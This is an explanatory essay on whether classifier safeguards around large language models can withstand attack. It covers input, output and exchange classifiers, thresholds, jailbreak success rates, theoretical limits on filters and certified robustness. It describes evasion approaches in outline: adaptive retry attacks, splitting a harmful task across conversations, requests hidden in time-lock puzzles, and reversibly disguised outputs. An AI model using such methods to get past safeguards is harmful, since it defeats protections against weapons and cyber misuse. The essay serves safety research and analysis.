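# Will classifier-based AI safeguards ever become robust to attack?

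## What safeguard classifiers do and what "robust" could mean

A safeguard classifier is a machine-learning model used to determine whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful enough to block. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers alongside the main model. The companies mainly want to keep people from misusing a few of the model's dangerous skills, chiefly in biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, while letting everyone else use it for ordinary work.

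Classifiers have had a known weakness since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers later found similar failures in language models, robot controllers and superhuman Go programs. Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that they knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Whether safeguard classifiers can become an exception depends partly on how they fit into the system around them and partly on what "robust" means.

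### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a nurse asks Claude Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic released in June 2026, how manufacturers make a live vaccine. The question is harmless but difficult for a biology safeguard to handle because, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

In the simplest arrangement, an input classifier first reads what the user sends. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one at Anthropic by further training a language model on this single task. Another language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. For instance, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. The researchers then added translated, paraphrased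 and disguised copies of the examples to teach the classifier the topic and not just the usual wording.

If the input classifier lets the question through, the main model receives it. That model has a defence of its own, since companies train their models to decline dangerous requests. The two mechanisms are separate, and Anthropic tells software developers which of them stopped a request. An attacker has to beat both. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such "guardrails", write the condition for a successful attack with prompt P and answer R as

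Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R) = harmful,

with R in place of P in the first half if the guardrail checks answers. A prompt that slips past the classifier and then meets a refusal from the main model has gained the attacker nothing.

An output classifier reads what the model writes. People expect a chatbot's answer to appear word by word, so the classifier has to judge the answer before it is finished. Sharma and colleagues had theirs produce a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). The score estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a set value. The system cannot take back text the user has already seen, so the researchers trained the classifier partly on the highest score it had reached up to each point, not only on the latest one.

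Some answers look innocent until they are read next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. To save money, it also splits the work into two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal activations as input, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the probe uses some extra computing but never reaches the user, so the designers can let the probe flag exchanges freely. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the version that Sharma and colleagues proposed for public use.

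OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar system. Classifiers on the internal activations of the two stronger GPT-5.6 models can pause an answer partway through, and a separate check then determines whether it resumes or ends. A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation and sends anything that touches on biology or computer attacks to a "safety reasoner", a language model that classifies the answer against a list of threats.

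The system can now answer the nurse's question, block it, or fall back to a weaker model that answers instead. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, so in June she would probably have got her answer from one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. OpenAI shows users a message about additional safety checks and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model. With a fallback, a wrong block does much less harm because she still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

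Because the classifiers sit outside the main model, a company can also use different ones for different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Companies also review accounts and issue bans. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail.

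### The threshold

This kind of classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, since a nurse and a would-be poisoner may use much the same words. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. With the threshold at zero, the system would block everything, so no attack could succeed, but nobody could use it. A claim about robustness therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

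Developers decide how many wrong blocks they will accept, then try to catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in their test set while staying within set limits on wrong blocks. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point on a public collection of real multi-turn chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their system to refuse 0.1% of the same collection.

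A prototype that Sharma and colleagues built for maximum robustness refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Their later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the 2026 system flagged 0.05%. Changing the threshold alone could not reduce refusals this much without giving up most of the protection. Much of the improvement came from better training data and designs, which separate harmful requests from ordinary ones more cleanly and so improve the tradeoff between protection and mistaken refusals at every threshold.

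Anthropic publicly made the same change to Fable 5's biology safeguards. It sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the "safety margin", and the company made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August the company rewrote the biology constitution to exempt harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It also verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, a looser assurance than a measured catch rate. The main model's own refusals can also improve on both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones.

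### Attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, one well-known image classifier identifies an apple as an iPod when the apple has a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on it. In research on images, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when each has been attacked within stated limits, such as a maximum change to any pixel. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

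A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A mild example is persuading a cooking assistant restricted to recipes to write a football report. Most jailbreaks unlock only one or a few behaviours. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, because causing serious harm usually takes many steps.

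Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs help with N steps in a row. If each step independently has a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model's weakness is its assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker who has found a prompt that works on step three will try it on step four, where a universal jailbreak would work again.

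How hard any of this is depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and how many tries they get. A bicycle lock may stop a passer-by with two minutes but not a gang with a power saw. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the classifier's weights, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, they see only its responses, though even these help. Anthropic at first hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause few false positives. The company called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

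An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, a spam filter that blocks the word "lottery" may catch all of last year's spam but miss a message from a sender who learns the rule and writes "l0ttery". Companies look for such failures by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. They often report the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests on which an attack works. SC Media reported tests of Fable 5 with and without adaptive attacks. Its safeguards blocked every offensive computer-security task when the tester made no effort to evade them. Only the adaptive test bears on what a determined person could do. In that test, an automated attacker that could back up and try again whenever it was blocked had a success rate of 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks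 were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic work.

### Three bars for robustness

People who argue about whether classifiers can become robust often have different standards in mind.

The strictest standard is a no-error bar, which requires that no input ever fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a search over all possible prompts for the one most likely to produce a harmful answer. A system clears the no-error bar only if that search finds no prompt that works. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just twenty tokens, so testing can find failures but can never rule them out. The companies do not promise this much. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model.

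*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Gleave and his colleagues, sets a deliberately low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. Bounded losses are acceptable, such as an attacker permanently tricking an AI system into giving away 10% more in a trade, or diverting most of its resources for a while, provided that the damage is not lasting and the attacker eventually runs out of tricks. The paper is about AI systems in general, including ones that attack each other, but the same standard can apply to safeguard classifiers, where a leaked answer would be tolerable but a biological attack would not. Gleave and his colleagues put the chance that nobody ever meets the standard at 35%.

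Another possible standard is that attacks remain possible but take more time, effort or money than the attackers a safeguard is meant to stop can spend. This is roughly what the companies now aim for. OpenAI wants an attacker to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic describes successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 as very costly to produce. In the simplest case, where each attempt takes an amount of effort c and succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the first success takes c/p on average. A success rate of 5.4% would mean about nineteen attempts. That wouldn't deter anyone if attempts were free, but it would deter many people if each one took a day's work or risked the loss of their account.

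The gap between the no-error bar and the cost bar has existed in ordinary software for decades. Gleave and colleagues note that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take full control remotely, but that most attackers cannot find one. A guarded language model can be in the same position. When Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed an early exchange classifier, one tester found a universal jailbreak after 100 hours of work. The system plainly failed the no-error bar. It may well have passed the cost bar against an impatient amateur with no special skill, but it did not pass against a state weapons programme, since 100 hours is two and a half weeks of one employee's time.

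A classifier that meets the bar for attacker effort can also fail it when circumstances change. The 100 hours are the time it takes to discover an attack, and if the finder publishes the method, the next attacker needs almost no time. The effort required also depends on what the attacker can see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had access to the wording of OpenAI's policies and to live feedback from GPT-5.6's classifiers, and it often developed universal jailbreaks for computer-security tasks within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

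The cost bar also doesn't settle whether a catastrophe can happen. A system might keep out every amateur and still fail the no-catastrophe bar because one well-funded group gets through. It might also be easy to jailbreak but cause no catastrophe, if the model behind the classifiers can't provide anything that a search engine wouldn't. The risk therefore also depends on capability gain, or uplift, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.

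### What a forecast has to fix

The claim that "classifiers will become robust" is too vague to score. A scorable version would be that by the end of 2028, five outside testers with $100,000, three months and black-box access will fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological-weapons questions in the most capable public model, while its classifiers block at most 0.1% of harmless requests. This version specifies the bar for robustness (here, the cost of an attack), the attacker, the domain of harm, the tolerated false-positive rate and the date. The 2023 forecast from Gleave and colleagues specifies the bar but doesn't specify a particular attacker or a false-positive rate, and it measures time by the arrival of "transformative AI", which has no agreed calendar date.

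The domain matters because classifiers work better in some domains than in others. On OpenAI's sets of difficult cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. The false-positive rate also needs a stated population. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrong blocks rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so a rate that looks negligible across all users can be a serious nuisance to chemists.

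The harm a jailbreak does depends on the date, because other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe that month, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero for the same output, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

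## Theory: when robust classification is impossible or costly

Since 2018, researchers have published several theorems about the limits of classifier robustness. None of them settles the question, because they all depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed, what an attacker may change, or how much computing a filter can use. The theorems about image classifiers mostly concern small changes to the long list of numbers that represents an image. Those about language-model filters concern what a text means or does, and they draw on cryptography and the theory of computation.

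### Rare errors that lie close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain studied a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface, they found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away. That is very close for this space, where the two nearest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

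The cause is a fact about high-dimensional spheres: nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose that a classifier's errors fill 1% of the surface. The arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else is a single round cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, though, a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to stretch nearly to the equator, so most other points are near its edge. Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a limit that holds for any classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

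Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves only a share μ of a bell curve beyond it. For an error rate of 1% that number is 2.33, so the distance is at most about 0.10. To raise the limit to 0.23, the error rate has to fall to one in ten million. The networks that the researchers trained came close to the limit, so a better design would have gained little without also reducing the error rate.

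The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One of the networks in the study learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. With only a million examples, the same network got the boundary wrong in 325 of the 500 directions, even though its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) gives an even easier solution, which is to measure how far the point is from the centre. The task itself is easy, but ordinary training tends to leave a very small error rate, and in 500 dimensions that is enough to leave the classifier open to attack.

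Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take any class, say "cat", that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the cube. Everything it calls something else then fills at least half of the cube, and in high dimensions the points within a short step of half a cube make up nearly all of it. So most cats are either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an error. The share for which this holds is at least

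1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the peak density of the class compared with that of images made of random pixels. If U is 1 and ε is 1, the share is 99.97%. For comparison, the diagonal of the cube for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, is 388.

Real photographs of cats look nothing like random pixels, so their U may be enormous. If it were 10^1000, the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 19. Nobody knows the true figure. Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged once distances are rescaled. Small colour photographs with about as many dimensions as the enlarged digits were far easier to attack, which they attributed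 to the photographs' greater variety. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

Theory has advanced little since. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) observes that if natural images are concentrated in small regions of the cube, the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems fail, and theory alone can't determine whether adversarial examples are avoidable. A robust classifier would exist if the classes were also well separated, but checking this is generally intractable for real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise treats the sphere results as a warning and doubts that they alone explain adversarial examples in practice.

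### The Gaussian example

One version of the argument assumes nothing about how photographs are distributed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add random noise to copies of a single photograph, drawing the noise for each number in the image independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong.

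If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise directly toward the boundary matters. That part is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and it exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of cases. So if the noise causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary lies 2.33σ from the original photograph. The noise as a whole has a component for each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers, so its typical length is σ√150,528, or about 388σ. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 167 times smaller than the random noise.

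Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, but if the boundary is curved, the original photograph could be farther away. In practice, Ford and colleagues found that neural networks behaved much as the flat-boundary formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, the formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error of a given kind, and an attack found such an error at 0.189.

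Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 2.33σ to 4.65σ requires reducing the error rate on noisy copies from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Randomized smoothing, a certification method, uses the same geometry to guarantee that no error lies within a certain distance.

A prompt has no obvious equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. An attacker can rewrite the whole request as long as the meaning survives. The geometric theorems don't cover such changes, but they do help explain why a classifier's very low error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor measure of how far an attacker has to search to find an error.

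### The price in accuracy

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task in which each input belongs to class +1 or −1. Each input contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

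Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this mean is more accurate than one that uses the strong clue, which is right 95% of the time.

If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, they can shift all the weak clues of a +1 input from an average of +0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The accurate classifier is then right about 0.13% of the time. The classifier that uses the strong clue still scores 95%, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

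No cleverer combination of the clues avoids this. To be very accurate, a classifier has to follow the weak clues in the 5% of cases where the strong clue is wrong. An attacker can fake the weak clues in the 95% of cases where the strong clue is right, and the classifier will follow them there too. The ratio of 95 to 5 is 19, and by the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% when ordinary accuracy is 99%, or 76% when it is 96%.

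Safeguard classifiers may face a similar trade-off. Vocabulary and tone probably separate many harmful requests from harmless ones in everyday traffic, but an attacker can easily change both. A classifier that ignores them is harder to fool but blocks more harmless requests by mistake. How many more depends on how reliable the remaining clues are. The theorem can't be used to estimate this, because it assumes a strong clue that is wrong 5% of the time. If the strong clue were never wrong, there would be no trade-off. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey of methods that train classifiers on attacked inputs, reports an argument by Yang and colleagues that the trade-off seen in practice may come from the training methods rather than the task.

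### The price in data and model size

Robustness may also need more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two overlapping clouds of points in n dimensions, one for each class. The overlap is set so that one training example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. To be equally accurate against an attacker who can change each coordinate of a point by a fixed small amount, any learning method needs about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For a 224×224 colour image, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388.

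This is because one training example gives a very noisy estimate of the difference between the classes. On an ordinary input, the errors in different dimensions mostly cancel out, but an attacker can shift the input in each dimension so that the errors add up. Training on more examples averages out the noise.

In an exception from the same paper, every number in the original input is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then undo a small attack by first rounding each number to the nearer of the two, so it doesn't need extra data. Pictures of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers had early success with them and much less with colour photographs.

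*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) seems to contradict the finding that robustness requires extra examples. It proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, if the number must be sufficient for every possible distribution of data. The method trains many robust classifiers on random halves of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. Both results can be true because some distributions are so hard to learn in the ordinary sense that robustness raises the worst case by at most a constant factor, while for an easy distribution like the two clouds the difference is large.

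For safeguards, the more important condition in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem is that the learner starts with the full set of changes the attacker may make. For images, that set can be defined by a maximum change to each pixel, but nobody has a list of all the ways to rephrase a dangerous request.

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, find that a model needs about m parameters (adjustable numbers) to fit m training examples at all, but about m × n to fit them smoothly, where n is again the number of dimensions. Fitting them smoothly means that a small change in the input can't produce a large change in the output.

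The proof is a counting argument. Let L be the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. When the input has a large number of dimensions, n, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so the chance that any particular function matches m random labels is at most about e^(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about mn/L². A smaller model can fit the data only with a larger L, so its output changes abruptly somewhere.

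Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in what they called a highly speculative exercise, that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion. The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits the data more closely than the noise warrants, and that the data are spread out much like points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the last assumption, and its requirement is much weaker, so about m parameters may be enough. In either version, a smooth fit requires enough parameters, but having them does not guarantee one. Training still has to find the smooth function, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some artificial tasks have a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can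 learn.

### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that letting a classifier reject tampered inputs, instead of having to label them correctly, at most doubles the size of the attack it can withstand. Any detector that labels untouched inputs correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version changed by up to ε, can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes of up to ε/2.

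Suppose someone alters a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the detector's label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. The original is always one such picture. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector labels it "cat". Engineers use the same reasoning in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect two errors can correct one.

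The search would take far too long to run on a neural network, so the construction is impractical. Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Nobody had built such a classifier, even with no limit on computing time, so he thought it more likely that the results were wrong. Later attacks did break many of the detectors.

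The theorem holds for any measure of distance, including a count of changed words, so it gives some reason to doubt that adding a jailbreak detector to a fragile safeguard will make the whole system robust. But it doesn't rule out a robust detector that rejects many untouched inputs, which for a safeguard means more false positives. It also doesn't rule out a fast detector for some task where every equally robust classifier is too slow to be useful.

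### Filters that judge meaning

For language models, the changes can be large. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can judge every text correctly by its meaning, because some texts are computer programs. For example, a filter might have to block any program that deletes the user's files. An attacker could take any program A and write a new program that runs A and then deletes the files. The new program reaches the deletion step only if A finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, so no filter can always be right about programs built this way. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Such questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program.

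Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter, one that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A filter is an algorithm, so a perfect one would decide the policy. An undecidable policy can't have a filter with finitely many errors either, because adding a list of the exceptions would make that filter perfect. Every filter for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many errors, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

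A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still err very rarely in practice. A real chatbot's answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and in principle a huge table could list the right verdict for each. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply in that case, though no general method exists for producing the tables. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error rate. For any fixed pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and blocks harmless answers as rarely as one likes.

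Amer and colleagues treat attackers separately because they don't follow a fixed pattern of ordinary use. If attackers send a fraction *a* of all requests, succeed with probability *s*, and cause a loss of at least *L* each time they succeed, the expected loss per request is at least *a* × *s* × *L*. With one malicious request in a million, a success rate of 1% and a loss of $1 billion, this minimum is $10 per request, however well the filter handles ordinary users' requests.

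A safeguard can sometimes enforce a rule exactly if it monitors actions instead of text. A monitor that sees each command an AI agent issues, and can stop it, can block every command to delete a file without predicting anything. This works when the harm is an action that someone can name in advance and intercept. It does not help when the harm comes from providing information, such as advice on biological weapons, because the monitor then has to classify text.

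Glukhov and colleagues also give a result for answers with a maximum length. An answer can carry the same content in disguise if the recipient knows how to undo the disguise. Suppose the model can apply any reversible disguise a user asks for, and the filter has access only to the answer, with no information about what the recipient can undo. Any text might then stand for any other, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything. This relies on the strong assumptions that the model carries out arbitrary transformations without mistakes and that the filter has no access to the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result doesn't hold for filters that also process the input, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

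Their other argument, which doesn't depend on undecidability, is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one exchange at a time can classify every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version of this idea, a story in which several robots that aren't permitted to hurt anyone together poison a man, each by performing a step that looks innocent.

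This argument is limited because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. In the extreme case, the parts are letters of the alphabet, and someone who can arrange them into the forbidden text already has it. The importance of this kind of attack therefore depends on how much capability the attacker gains, which is greater when the difficulty lies in the parts rather than the plan. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a computer-security problem and use access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

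### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter normally has much less computing power than the model it protects. They give two reasons. A company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it instead of the model, and a filter that powerful would raise the question of who checks it. Cost is also a practical reason, because a second model of the same size that read everything would add far more to the computing bill than Anthropic's small probes do.

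The proof uses this difference to hide a message in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device from the 1990s. The puzzle is quick to make but slow to open. Opening it takes a set number of calculations that have to be done one after another, so extra computers don't make it faster.

An ordinary prompt contains many arbitrary choices of wording. Ball and colleagues construct prompts in which those choices encode a harmful request locked in a cryptographic puzzle, and the result reads like any innocent prompt. The model has enough time to extract the puzzle, solve it and act on the request, but a much faster filter does not. If such a filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, it would break the puzzle faster than cryptographers believe is possible. If they are right, no efficient prompt filter exists for this model.

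The weak point is the phrase "for this model". Ball and colleagues built a model that looks for sealed messages in its prompts and obeys them, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses often appear later in real systems. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a type of flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

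The theorem also concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals. The probes that Anthropic and OpenAI now use read the model's internal activations, so they benefit from computation the model has already done. If a model did open a sealed request, its activations might contain traces of the opened version, but the theorem leaves open whether a probe would detect them.

Giving only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, as Anthropic does, would not be enough by itself. The first stage, which uses little compute, has to flag the exchange as suspicious, and in the construction it can't do that if it sees only the prompt.

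Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. They assume that the harm in an answer can be extremely hard to recognise from the text, and give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. The assumption is reasonable for complicated plans with delayed effects, but less so for a laboratory protocol that a specialist would recognise at once. Ball and colleagues also say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

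### How far the theorems reach

People are the usual counterexample to the idea that robust classification is impossible. They often still recognize a photograph after a change that makes a neural network misclassify it, so some physical system can evidently do better. This evidence is a little circular, because researchers normally choose changes that people don't notice. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score lower than machines on some image tests, possibly because the machines use fragile clues that people ignore. For safeguards, the fair comparison is with a human expert who reads each request. Such an expert would recognize many harmful requests that had been reworded, but could still believe a convincing lie about who was asking, or answer a harmless request that was part of a harmful plan.

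The theorems also differ in how closely they describe a deployed safeguard. Those on spheres and cubes rest on assumptions that real photographs probably violate and that hardly make sense for text. The undecidability result, strictly speaking, no longer applies once answers have a maximum length. Nobody has reason to build the model that defeats every prompt filter. The argument about harmless parts is much closer to practice, since it needs only separate conversations and a user with a plan. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness would also affect any classifier that uses clues an attacker can fake.

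These results don't rule out a safeguard that takes too much work for attackers to beat. Most of the theorems show that errors exist, which is enough to fail the no-error bar, but they don't measure how much work it takes to find one. A twenty-character password also fails the no-error bar, because some guess would succeed, but it is still a good password. Shafahi and colleagues list this as one way around their own result, since adversarial examples may exist everywhere but be too hard to compute. The theorem of Ball and colleagues comes closest to ruling this out, because their harmful prompts take little computation to produce, but it does so only for models built to obey those prompts.

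Anyone can calculate how many guesses a random password will withstand on average, but none of these theorems gives a minimum for the effort needed to jailbreak a guarded language model. Estimates of that effort therefore have to come from actual attempts.

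## Certified robustness and how far its guarantees reach

Certified robustness for an image classifier is proved separately for each image. Each proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no change to the image below a stated size, called the radius, will alter the classifier's label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least that radius.

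Researchers wanted certificates because defences without them kept failing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that the most anyone can say for an uncertified defence is that a specific attack found no errors, and that stronger attacks later broke many such defences. A certificate rules out successful attacks that use only the changes it covers, so an attacker who wants a different answer has to make a bigger change or a different kind of change.

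### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get certificates for large classifiers. It builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. To classify a photograph, the new classifier makes many copies and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. The base classifier labels each copy, and the new classifier outputs the most common label.

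A certificate also requires an estimate of p, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate p. They replaced the estimate with a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The radius depends only on p and σ.

Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". If an attacker changes the photograph by a total distance D, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by D. The proof limits how many "cat" votes this shift can remove. Only p is known about the base classifier, so the limit must hold for the worst classifier consistent with p. That classifier labels as "dog" the copies that lie farthest in the direction of the attacker's change, so its boundary is flat and at right angles to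 the change.

A share p of a bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean, so this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original photograph. After the attack, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − D, and the share of "cat" votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. This is more than half whenever D is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). "Cat" therefore keeps its majority against every change shorter than

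R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The geometry is the same as in Ford and colleagues' Gaussian example, but here it gives a guarantee because the vote averages over the noise. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

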